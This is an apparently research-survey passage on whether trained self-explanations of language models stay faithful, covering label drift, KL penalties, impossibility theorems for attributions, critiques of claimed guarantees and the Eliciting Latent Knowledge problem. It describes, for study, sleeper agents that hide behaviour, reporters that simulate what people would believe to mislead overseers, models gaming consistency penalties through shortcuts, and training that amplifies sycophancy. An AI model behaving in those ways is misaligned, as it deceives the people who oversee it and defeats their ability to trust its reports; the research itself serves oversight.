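Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees a growing need for interpretability tools, partly because models now do more of their thinking without showing it in their text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Investigations of misbehaviour also need interpretability tools, because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that could help with safety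 immediately or within 18 months.

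## Do trained explanations keep up when the model changes?

A label that records what influenced a model describes the model as it was when the label was made. Li and colleagues kept their labels accurate by freezing the target model and training a copy to explain it. But when a model learns to explain itself, the same parameters produce its answers and its explanations, so training can change how it answers while the labels stay the same. The model may end up explaining an earlier version of itself.

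This drift can be large. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to exam questions. After training with no safeguard against drift, the model still gave its original answers both with and without the hint on about 54% of questions. Most of the change came within the first 1,000 training steps, and almost all of it was in the answers to questions with hints. One possible reason is that each label ends with the answer the model gives without the hint, so training teaches it to produce that answer when the hint is present.

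An earlier experiment suggested that explanations might partly follow such changes. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character. They then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in prediction. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, 35.4% of its predictions matched the new behaviour, 21.7% matched the old, and over 40% matched neither.

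### Fixed labels, with a term that holds the answers in place

Guo and colleagues tested this on questions about what influenced an answer. Their method has four steps.

1. The original model answers each question with and without a cue. A fixed template turns the two answers into a label, such as "the response would change to B".
2. They fine-tune the model to produce that label when asked how its answer would change if the cue were removed. At the same time, they penalise it for moving away from its original answers.
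3. The trained model answers a new set of questions with and without the cue, which gives labels for its current behaviour.
4. They compare its explanations on those questions with the labels for its current behaviour and with the labels for the original model.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{0}(y \mid x) \parallel p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

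where $q$ is a question about a cue, $e$ is the label, $x$ is an ordinary question, $y$ is its answer, and $p_0$ is the original model. The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss on the explanations. The second is not a mismatch penalty, because it compares the model's answers with its earlier answers and ignores the explanations. In the main experiments λ was 1.

The KL term reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, partly because it penalises some changes much more than others. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45. Swapping the two changes the preferred answer, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. If the original model had given A 0.95, moving to the same final probabilities (0.45 for A and 0.55 for B) would produce a divergence of 0.59. The remaining drift is therefore probably concentrated on questions where the original model was nearly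 undecided.

In the first of three tasks, the cue was a line such as "Hint: A" added to an exam question. In the second, the model judged whether Reddit users who had described a conflict were in the wrong, and the cue was a system prompt that framed the story. In the third, the model decided whether to comply with a request, and the cue was a system prompt about the user's role, such as an assistant at an after-school programme for children. This task is harder because another model has to read a long response and decide whether it was a refusal.

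### Explanations of the current model

In the example that Guo and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the trained model has stopped following a hint that swayed the original:

| | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | Would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | Would not change |

The trained model predicts that the answer would not change, which is true of itself but not of the original model. If it had learned to describe the original model, it would have predicted a change.

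On questions where the two sets of labels disagreed, the explanations matched the current model 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. The labels mostly agreed, so the overall difference was smaller. With exam hints, about 88% of the explanations matched the current model and 78.5% matched the original. Without this training, the original model explained itself correctly only 14% to 18% of the time on the three tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. Four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also explained their current behaviour better than their original behaviour after the training.

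The trained model had never seen the original model's labels for these new questions, so it had no memorised labels to override. It had learned a way of answering questions about cues, and its answers matched its present behaviour more closely than its past behaviour.

Without the KL term, the explanations on all three tasks fitted the original model better than the current one. Scoring against the original model's labels would therefore overstate how well the model trained without the KL term explains itself, and understate how well the model trained with it does. A fairly weak KL term was enough to make the explanations fit the current model better, starting at a λ of about 0.005.

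### Did the explanations follow the answers?

Explanations and answers can also come to agree because the answers become simpler. Guo and colleagues checked for this by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the trained model's answers and explanation labels. If the new behaviour were easier to explain, this copy should have learned it easily. It matched the trained model's labels 78.5% of the time, the same rate at which the trained model had matched the original model's labels. The trained model also had not started choosing the same option every time, and it was good at recognising both when a hint mattered and when it didn't.

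This control does not rule out that the answers might have shifted towards what the model's own explanations predicted, including their mistakes. An outside copy would not share those mistakes, so it would not benefit from such a shift, and the control would give the same result. Experiments that change the answers independently, by training on other data, are better evidence that the explanations follow the answers rather than the reverse.

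Guo and colleagues also looked for shared computation inside the model using activation patching. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the answer to one question but not the other. They patched activations from one question into the other, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far this moved the answer and how far it moved the explanation:

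$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's raw score for an output, before the score is converted to a probability. If the source run gives 6, the target run gives 2 and the patched run gives 4, the patch has moved the score halfway, so the value is 0.5.

Across positions, the effects on answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the KL term, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. Some correlation is expected because the explanation prompt contains the whole exam question, so disturbing the question can affect both outputs. But this applies to all three models, so the differences between them suggest that training tied the explanation more closely to the computation behind the answer.

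The 0.89 figure is for answers given with the hint present, but the explanation has to say what the answer would be without it. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test on answers without the hint, the effects of patching were about half as large. They correlated with the effects on the explanation only when the patch came from a question where the hint mattered and went into one where it did not. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for why the correlation appeared in only one direction. This version of the test is also noisier, because the patched tokens differ between the two prompts. The evidence that the answer and the explanation share computation is therefore weaker for what the model would answer without the hint, which is the part of the explanation a user most needs.

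### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Guo and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how well the labels fit the model as it trains. To test this, they recomputed the labels from the current model at every training step, keeping a chosen share correct and replacing the rest with random wrong ones. When at least 70% were correct, the explanations fitted the current model better than they fitted the original model. At 60% or below, they fitted neither. The model kept about half of its original pairs of answers throughout, so its closeness to the labels mattered more here than its closeness to the original model.

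The main experiment's results fit this threshold. The model's answers stayed about 86% the same during training with the KL term and 54% the same without it.

But the relabelling experiment measures how many random errors the training can tolerate, which is a little different from testing out-of-date labels. Its correct labels describe the current model, so a model that learns from them should explain its current behaviour better than its old behaviour. The errors in out-of-date labels are not random, because the labels consistently describe one other model, and a network could learn that model's behaviour.

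Guo and colleagues also tested labels with errors of that kind by replacing Qwen's labels with ones that described Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the KL term kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of questions. As the share of Llama's labels rose from none to all, the accuracy of Qwen's explanations of itself fell from 88% to 69%. At every mixture, though, the explanations matched Qwen's current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of either original model.

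This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 70%, since 53% is well below it. The difference may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The relabelling experiment used a rate five times the usual one, because at the usual rate even very noisy labels did little damage. The 70% threshold is therefore probably specific to that set-up. The Llama result is more encouraging for developers, who might be able to reuse labels across similar models, but 19 points is a large loss when labels for the right model only require running it twice per question.

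Guo and colleagues think the Llama experiment adds to the case for privileged access. But, as in Li and colleagues' hint task, Qwen may only have worked out how it would answer without the hint.

### Evidence against the simple account

In a test of six learning rates, the explanations fit the current model better than the original by the widest margin where the labels were most out of date. At the lowest rate, they fit the current model no better than the original. As the rate rose, the model drifted further from the original and its explanations became less accurate for both, but their fit to the original fell faster. If drift broke the link between the model and its explanations by making the labels out of date, more drift should have narrowed the margin.

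Guo and colleagues report this as evidence against their hypothesis. They suggest that large steps might push the model to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them, but they haven't tested this. A wide gap isn't valuable in itself. A model whose explanations are 60% accurate about itself and 30% accurate about its predecessor has a wider gap than one that scores 88% and 78%, but its users are worse off.

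The effect also depends on the training method. The main experiments updated all of the model's parameters. With LoRA, the effect was absent or slightly reversed when the rank, which controls how many parameters are added, was 80 or lower. It appeared at rank 96 and grew with rank up to 256, the highest tested. The model's answers drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift can't explain the failures at low rank. Most developers who train explanations on a budget use LoRA, often at ranks below 96.

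### Newly trained behaviour

A stronger test is to teach the model something new and see whether it can explain that too. Guo and colleagues invented multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, such as the label a fictitious classification scheme gives to a "sorvian crystal specimen". They trained Qwen3-8B on the answers to these questions while it learned to explain hints on real exam questions, but they never showed it an explanation for an invented question.

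The model's explanations of how a hint affected its answers were 90.5% accurate on the invented questions it had trained on and 79.8% accurate on invented questions it had never seen. A second model, given the same explanation training but no invented questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour. The first model's new behaviour came from outside data, so it can't have arisen from answers shifting to fit the explanations. This experiment is therefore the best evidence that explanations can change to match a model's answers.

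The model could explain itself without any record of how the hint affected its computation. It nearly always followed the hint when given an unfamiliar invented question, so it could recall which option it would pick unaided and check whether the hint named the same one, as it did about a quarter of the time. This takes some self-knowledge, and the original model couldn't do it from a few examples.

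Two other studies found that models can describe behaviour they have recently learned. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) fine-tuned models to weigh the attributes of a choice in particular ways and found that they could report those weights accurately. Training the models to report their weights made the reports more accurate, including for decisions they had not learned through fine-tuning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to certain prompts with assigned words. The model also learned to name those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although its training contained no such questions.

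The paper itself offers a mundane explanation for the second result. The model has linked a prompt to a word, so it produces that word when someone asks about the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more general doubt. In the self-report tests it covers, a simple linear classifier did as well as the model, using only the initial numerical representations of the input, before the model had processed them. A model can therefore pass such tests without consulting its own computation.

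### Ordinary training data

In practice, explanation training would run alongside other training that changes a model in less obvious ways. Guo and colleagues tried four combinations. In two, the model learned to explain hints while training on either real user conversations or unusually warm and empathetic replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. In the other two, it learned to explain refusals while training on either general web text or examples of blunt refusals.

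All four changed the model's behaviour despite the KL term. In each case, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. They were also more accurate than explanations of the new behaviour from a model that had only the explanation training, so their accuracy didn't come only from behaviour that had stayed the same.

This suggests that a model's explanations might reveal side effects of training without new labels, for example if the warm replies make it defer more to hints. Scores on most general ability benchmarks changed by only about two points, but the model trained on refusals and web text lost about 5 points on school maths and 7 on a test of truthfulness. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the web text from that of the explanation training.

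### Tasks with a single known cue

Each of these models trained on one kind of cue, and the question always named the cue to consider, so the model never had to work out what had influenced it, as a model must when someone asks why it gave an answer. Cheah and colleagues found that a model can learn to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanations.

The method also needs cues that sometimes change the answer and sometimes don't. The refusal task had very few cases in which removing the cue led the model to refuse, so the model never learned to explain that it would have refused without the cue. This could be a serious limitation for safety training, which aims to make behaviour consistent and so removes the variation that explanation training needs.

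*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader range of influences. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function's output in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour.

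This training carried over to hints, which it had not targeted. On Reddit posts where the user had added an opinion, the trained Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where it did and 9% of those where it didn't. Before training, it had predicted a change every time. On exam questions the figures were 83% and 53%, so the trained model still often predicted a change when there was none.

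Karvonen and colleagues also worried about out-of-date labels, so they tried adding a KL term on 1% of the training samples to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The model's divergence from that behaviour was only 0.03, about as much as storing its parameters at lower precision would cause. The labels therefore remained almost entirely accurate, but the model's predictions did not improve.

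Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why explanations might not keep up. In their tests, a different model trained on the same labels predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did, which suggests that both learned general patterns about the target from the data. A model that predicts its own behaviour only from such patterns would have no way to detect when that behaviour drifts. Guo and colleagues compared predictions with old and new behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues did not, so the two studies don't directly conflict. It is still unknown whether explanations would keep up outside tasks with a single cue.

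### Methods that compute their labels once

Fixed labels are less of a problem than they first appear if the model's answers stay reasonably stable and someone checks whether the explanations describe the trained model that people will use. The only way to check this is to recompute the labels for a test set, which takes much less compute than recomputing them throughout training.

By that standard, CREDIT does fairly well. Zhou and colleagues compute their training labels once but, with one exception, evaluate against fresh ones, so their reported gains apply to the trained model. Their training text also includes the model's own earlier reasoning and answers, which probably limits drift much as a KL term would.

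Cheah and colleagues also keep their influence labels fixed. Their results are harder to interpret because they say in one place that the evaluation uses the trained model's decisions and in another that it uses the original model's. If it used the original model's, the explanations could score well even if they no longer fit the trained model.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers could also train explanations after all other training, using a KL term to keep the finished model's ordinary behaviour practically unchanged. The labels would then stay accurate, and it wouldn't matter whether explanations can keep up with changes in the model's behaviour.

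The remaining option is to refresh the labels. Hase and Potts do this before each round of training, but the labels then stay fixed for the whole round, which is usually 5 to 20 passes over the same data. Skipping the relabelling would be risky because they train their models with LoRA at rank 32, far below the rank at which Guo and colleagues first saw explanations match the current model better than the earlier one.

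## What can such a penalty guarantee?

A developer can relabel a test set after training and count how often the trained model's explanations disagree with the measured influences. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that even a perfect result on such a test would not establish faithfulness. The tests they reviewed mostly change a model's input and compare the outputs, and none of them compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer. A model could use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and still be consistent every time. A "sleeper agent", a model trained to hide a behaviour until some trigger appears, could also look consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say these tests measure self-consistency. When they ran several of the tests on the same models and data, the results differed widely, which would be odd if the tests all measured the same property.

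They also hold that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, so failing a test should count against an explanation. Real tests are too imprecise for this to always be true. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that inserting a word can shift a model's focus to another part of the question, and that part may then change the answer. An explanation that cites that part and ignores the inserted word is arguably right, but the test marks it as unfaithful.

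Looking inside the model wouldn't automatically show whether an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank say it is unclear how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Separate parameters may not matter much, since the explainers that Li and colleagues trained ran separately from the target model and still described it fairly well.

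### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for self-consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each response on its own, but many failures only become visible when someone compares responses. A model that adopts whatever its user believes can sound sensible in every single conversation. Their proposal is to score groups of responses together, for example by maximising

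$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective, $x_{1:n}$ are related inputs and $y_{1:n}$ are the model's responses to them. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. This is a mismatch penalty written as a reward and extended to any relation between responses. For a chain of thought, a trainer would change the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

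Pres and colleagues distinguish self-description, in which the model's account of itself changes to match its behaviour, from self-alignment, in which the behaviour changes to match the account. They expect progress on either to help the other. But $\phi$ has the same value in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a model began to admit a professor's influence or stopped following professors.

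A model can also be consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They would guard against this by combining the new term with ordinary helpfulness training, or by limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study it, so rewarding agreement among responses doesn't by itself favour good behaviour over bad.

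Their case is fairly convincing where people mainly want to predict behaviour. If a user learns from an explanation that the model would have answered "closed" without the metadata tag, the user can act on that regardless of what happened inside the model. How well a low penalty supports such predictions on new prompts is partly a statistical question.

### What a low mismatch rate establishes

Suppose a developer draws 2,000 new test pairs, each consisting of a question with and without a cue, and finds a mismatch between explanation and measurement in a share $\hat m$ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far $\hat m$ is likely to be from the true rate $m$ when there are $n$ pairs:

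$$P\big(|\hat m - m| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With $n = 2{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.030. A measured rate of 5% therefore puts the true rate between about 2% and 8%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every possible true rate. For rates near 5%, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 1 percentage point. A developer who finds no mismatches in 2,000 pairs can put the true rate below 0.15%.

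The pairs must be independent draws that were not used to train or choose the model. If the developer scores 20 versions of a model on the same 2,000 pairs and keeps the best one, the margin that covers all 20 is 4.1 points instead of 3.0. The inequality also assumes that the measurements are correct. If a single rerun mislabels an influence, that error is included in $m$ along with the model's own failures.

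If suggestions rarely change the model's answers, the overall rate is also a poor measure of the rate among influenced answers, so the developer should measure that rate separately. If suggestions change the answer in 3% of the 2,000 pairs, this separate rate rests on only about 60 pairs, which widens the margin to 18 points.

### When the prompts change

All of this applies only to the distribution of prompts and changes that the developer sampled. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of case $x$ in the test and $q(x)$ for its probability in use, and let $m(x)$ be the chance of a mismatch on that case. If no case is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in the test, then

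$$\sum_x q(x)\,m(x) \;\leq\; k\sum_x p(x)\,m(x)$$

A true rate of 5% in the test could become 20% in use if some cases are four times as likely in use as in the test. If some are 20 times as likely ($k = 20$), the limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

Suppose metadata tags appear in 1% of the test cases and the model's explanations are wrong in all of them. The other cases add 4 percentage points, so the mismatch rate on the test is 5%. If the same model is used as an agent that reads many files, it might meet such tags in 20% of its work, and its mismatch rate would then be about 23%.

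A developer who foresees this can test each kind of case separately and weight the results by how often each kind will occur. That gives a much tighter limit than multiplying by $k$, but it needs enough examples of each kind. With only the 20 tagged cases in a test of 2,000, the result for that kind would have a margin of 30 points.

If the developer never sampled a kind of change, $p(x)$ is zero for it and no finite $k$ exists, so the test provides no limit. This matters in practice, because models trained to name inserted adverbs mostly failed to name a teacher's opinion. To claim that explanations will stay accurate on new kinds of influence, a developer needs a reason other than a low test score to expect the training to generalise.

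### Models that behave alike but work differently

Any penalty computed only from outputs gives the same score to two models that produce the same outputs for every prompt. Suppose two such models both choose "open" because of a tag and both write "I went by the tag". In the first, the explanation draws on the internal signal that decided the answer. In the second, a separate routine looks for a tag in the prompt and gives it as the reason whenever the tag agrees with the answer. A behavioural penalty cannot favour the first model. Training might still produce one more often than the other for other reasons, for instance because it is easier to reach from the starting parameters.

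How much this matters depends on what the explanation claims. If the two models' outputs are identical on every possible prompt, their statements about how they would answer other prompts are equally true, and only their statements about their internal workings can differ in accuracy. In practice, the larger danger is that the models agree on every prompt in the test but differ elsewhere. The second model's routine might miss a tag in an unfamiliar format, or attribute an answer to a tag that happened to match it when the model reached that answer for other reasons.

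A penalty that uses gradients, attributions or activations can distinguish such models. What it guarantees depends on whether those measurements predict how the model responds to changes.

### Impossibility theorems for attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular attributions need not predict this at all. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

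- A method is complete if the attributions of all features sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as an empty input.
- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Even with one feature, an attribution with these properties can fail to show how the model responds to small changes in the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does near 1. If the model's output climbs from 0 to 1 early on and is flat around the input, the attribution is 1, although small changes to the input have no effect. If the output instead starts at 1, falls to 0 halfway, and is climbing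 steeply as it passes through 1 again at the input, the attribution is 0, although small changes have a large effect.

The general proof uses the same idea. Given any behaviour near the input and any target attribution, one can build a model that has that behaviour and depends on only one feature. Linearity and completeness make that feature's attribution equal to the model's output minus its average over the baseline. One can then change the function far from the input, where the baseline has some weight, until the average gives the target attribution, without changing the behaviour near the input.

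It follows that nobody can reliably infer the nearby behaviour from the attribution. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model reacts to a feature. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of spotting a model that reacts, and specificity the guaranteed chance of clearing one that doesn't. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on these attributions has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input, and that the class of models includes the constructed examples, as the class of ordinary neural networks does.

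"Guaranteed" here means for every model in the class, including contrived ones, so the theorem leaves open whether attributions work for typical models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

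The result also applies to a penalty that compares attributions for an answer with those for its explanation. Suppose the flat function above describes how strongly the model favours its answer, and a second function describes how strongly it favours its explanation. The second function has the same values at 0 and 1 but a steep slope at 1. The attributions match, so the penalty is zero, yet a small change to the input would affect the explanation but not the answer. Attributions can also differ when the answer and explanation respond to the input in the same way, because attributions can change while a model's predictions do not.

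The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which supplied half of the training labels in the experiments by Admoni and colleagues. It also assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, whereas a word that is either visible or masked has only two states. Shapley values can mislead even with two-state features, as the earlier "not good" example shows. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

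Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and running the model many times to answer it. For explanations, this favours penalties based on removing a cue from the prompt and running the model again.

### The theorems behind Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization

Some training methods come with theorems. Akter and colleagues reward a model for changing its answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, and they present this penalty as having "formal guarantees". Elsewhere in the paper, they more accurately call the theory "guiding principles rather than formal guarantees in practice".

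One theorem compares three measures, each a KL divergence between the model's answers before and after a change. Counterfactual sensitivity is the divergence after an edit to the reasoning. Comprehensiveness is the divergence after deleting some tokens, and sufficiency is the divergence after keeping only those tokens. The theorem assumes that the edit changes tokens that directly cause the answer, makes the essential part of the reasoning inconsistent, and leaves everything else as it was. Under these assumptions, counterfactual sensitivity is, on average, at least as large as the other two.

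This doesn't follow. Suppose the answer depends on a single sign in the reasoning, and the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 with a minus, 0.8 with a plus, and 0.5 with the sign deleted. Changing the minus to a plus meets all the assumptions, but the divergence is 0.037 after that edit and 0.368 after the deletion. The proof goes from the premise that an intervention can change the answers by any amount to the conclusion that the change is large. Even a correct version would show only that one measure gives larger numbers than the others, and larger numbers aren't necessarily better. A low sufficiency value, for instance, is good because it means the selected tokens are enough to reproduce the answer.

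Another theorem, closer to what a developer would want, concerns a shortcut, such as a keyword in the question that gives away the answer. Training supposedly produces a model that responds far more to its reasoning than to the shortcut if edits to the reasoning don't affect the shortcut, more than half of the reasoning's operators are open to edits, and λ is large enough.

According to the proof, the penalty has no gradient with respect to the shortcut, because the shortcut is the same before and after an edit. A small example contradicts this. Let the log-odds of the answer be $a + b$ with intact reasoning and $a - b$ with corrupted reasoning, where $a$ comes from the shortcut and $b$ from the reasoning. With $b = 1$, the divergence is 0.46 when $a = 0$ and 0.07 when $a = 3$, so it depends on the shortcut. In this case the mistake makes the method look weaker than it is, since the penalty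 discourages the shortcut. But the proof's conclusion still needs a different argument.

A harder problem is that even if the conclusion is true, a model could keep using the shortcut through the loophole described earlier, changing its answer whenever its equations don't hold. Such a model reacts strongly to corrupted reasoning, but it can still answer from the keyword when its reasoning is intact, as it normally is.

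Nobody can check whether λ was large enough either, because the theorem doesn't give the required value. A developer can't simply raise λ to be safe, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 80.5% to 76.8%.

The theorem about imperfect verifiers is sound but modest. The trainer skips the penalty when the verifier rejects an edit, so the average penalty is the share of edits accepted times the average divergence on those edits. If the verifier accepts 60% of edits and the average divergence on them is 1.5, the average penalty is 0.9. This measures the strength of the training signal, but doesn't show how faithful the trained model is.

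Akter and colleagues also tested their assumptions by annotating 200 chains of reasoning per dataset. They judged that the operators they edit are true causes of the answer in 85% of cases for school maths, 78% for questions that combine several documents and 71% for biomedical questions. But people reading a chain can only judge which symbols matter to the argument, not which ones the model used. The guarantee also doesn't weaken in proportion to the share of cases where the assumptions fail, because those cases can go wrong in any way.

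### The "Lyapunov" certificate

Basu and Chakraborty claim a stronger assurance for LC-CoSR, their method of rewarding a model when deleting a reasoning step changes its answer. They describe this assurance as a formal certificate that training preserves faithful reasoning. The method's name refers to the Lyapunov function, a concept from control theory. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, often similar to energy, that never rises as a system runs. Finding one can prove that the system stays near a stable state.

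Their function is

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{z}) \parallel P_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{z}_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the full reasoning and $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$. If an update would push $V$ below a floor, the trainer adjusts the update to stay above it. This is a constraint on training, without any proof that the model settles into a stable state.

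The floor was negative and KL divergence is never negative, so every model satisfies the constraint, even one that ignores its reasoning completely. No training method could have produced an update that needed adjusting. Basu and Chakraborty report that none did in 50 training steps, but they interpret this as a sign that their reward naturally preserves reasoning.

Keeping $V$ at or above a positive floor would guarantee only an average effect. With a floor of 0.1, deleting a step would shift the answers by at least 0.1 on average over the examples used to compute $V$. A model could meet that floor with a divergence of 10 on one example in a hundred, even if it ignored its reasoning on the other 99.

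The same paper includes a theorem that its necessity score, the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer, correctly estimates the causal effect of the steps. The theorem assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same text and treats the shortened reasoning as a normal chain of thought. Under those assumptions, the result nearly restates the definition, because a step has an effect exactly when deleting it changes the answer. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that a model that detects the missing step and compensates for it would bias the estimate.

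### Eliciting latent knowledge

A much-discussed problem in AI alignment shows why it is hard to do better. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast would still look fine, although the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. The researchers want to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

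The obvious approach is to train the reporter on simple situations in which people know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People are right on all the training questions, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a plan would fool people, in which case the human simulator reports that all is well. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

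Training against measured influences has a similar ambiguity. An explainer could report what influenced the answer, or it could predict what the developer's test will record. Both approaches give the same explanation when the test is right, but where the test is consistently wrong, predicting its results gives a lower penalty.

### Extra penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues discuss a series of penalties that might separate the two reporters when the training data can't. They argue that none of these penalties is sufficient, because each fails in some conceivable situation.

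Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator, because a human simulator needs a complicated model of how people draw conclusions. But translation becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts diverge from ours, and if they are very different, a full translation could be more complex than a model of a person. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for new solutions, lists arbitrarily severe mismatches of this kind among the features that make the problem especially hard.

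A penalty on computing time favors an honest reporter over a human simulator only if the honest reporter is faster. It should be faster when it only has to read off what the predictor has already worked out, since a human simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning. But if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the honest reporter may have to search all of those points to say where the diamond is. Imitating a person who glances at a video could take less time.

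*Dependence on downstream variables.* A trainer could penalise the reporter for using the predicted video, which is downstream of the events in the vault. The penalty is meant to discourage a human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, and spare a direct translator, which can use the events themselves. But because the events determine the video, a human simulator can avoid the penalty by working out from the upstream variables what the camera would show.

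A trainer could test for consistency by asking many related questions and penalising contradictions, in the hope that false answers are hard to keep consistent. But a person fooled by a good fake consistently believes that the diamond is safe and nobody has touched the camera, so a simulator of that person would be consistent too. Honest answers may do worse on such checks if human concepts fit the predictor's picture of the world only roughly. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the same gap between self-consistency and faithfulness.

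These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues count a strategy as failing if they can describe one plausible situation in which it goes wrong, however unlikely, so a simplicity or speed penalty might still work in many real systems. But the counterexamples show that developers can't rely on such a penalty without evidence about how the particular system represents things.

### Later work on the problem

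The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* group outside researchers' proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. A related idea, from the original report, is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator needs only the video, so it should work with almost any predictor, while a direct translator fits only the predictor it was trained on. The counterexample is a human simulator that first tests whether its predictor behaves as expected and gives useless answers if it doesn't. This simulator works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty.

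Other proposals tested whether the reporter contains a model of human judgement by using extra tasks that involve predicting people. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter could contain a scrambled version of such a model that does badly on these tasks, so poor performance would not show which kind of reporter it is.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the problem. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how the variables in an environment affect each other, what an agent can observe when it makes a decision, and what determines its reward. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. An agent is honest if its answers match its own beliefs, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to the environment.

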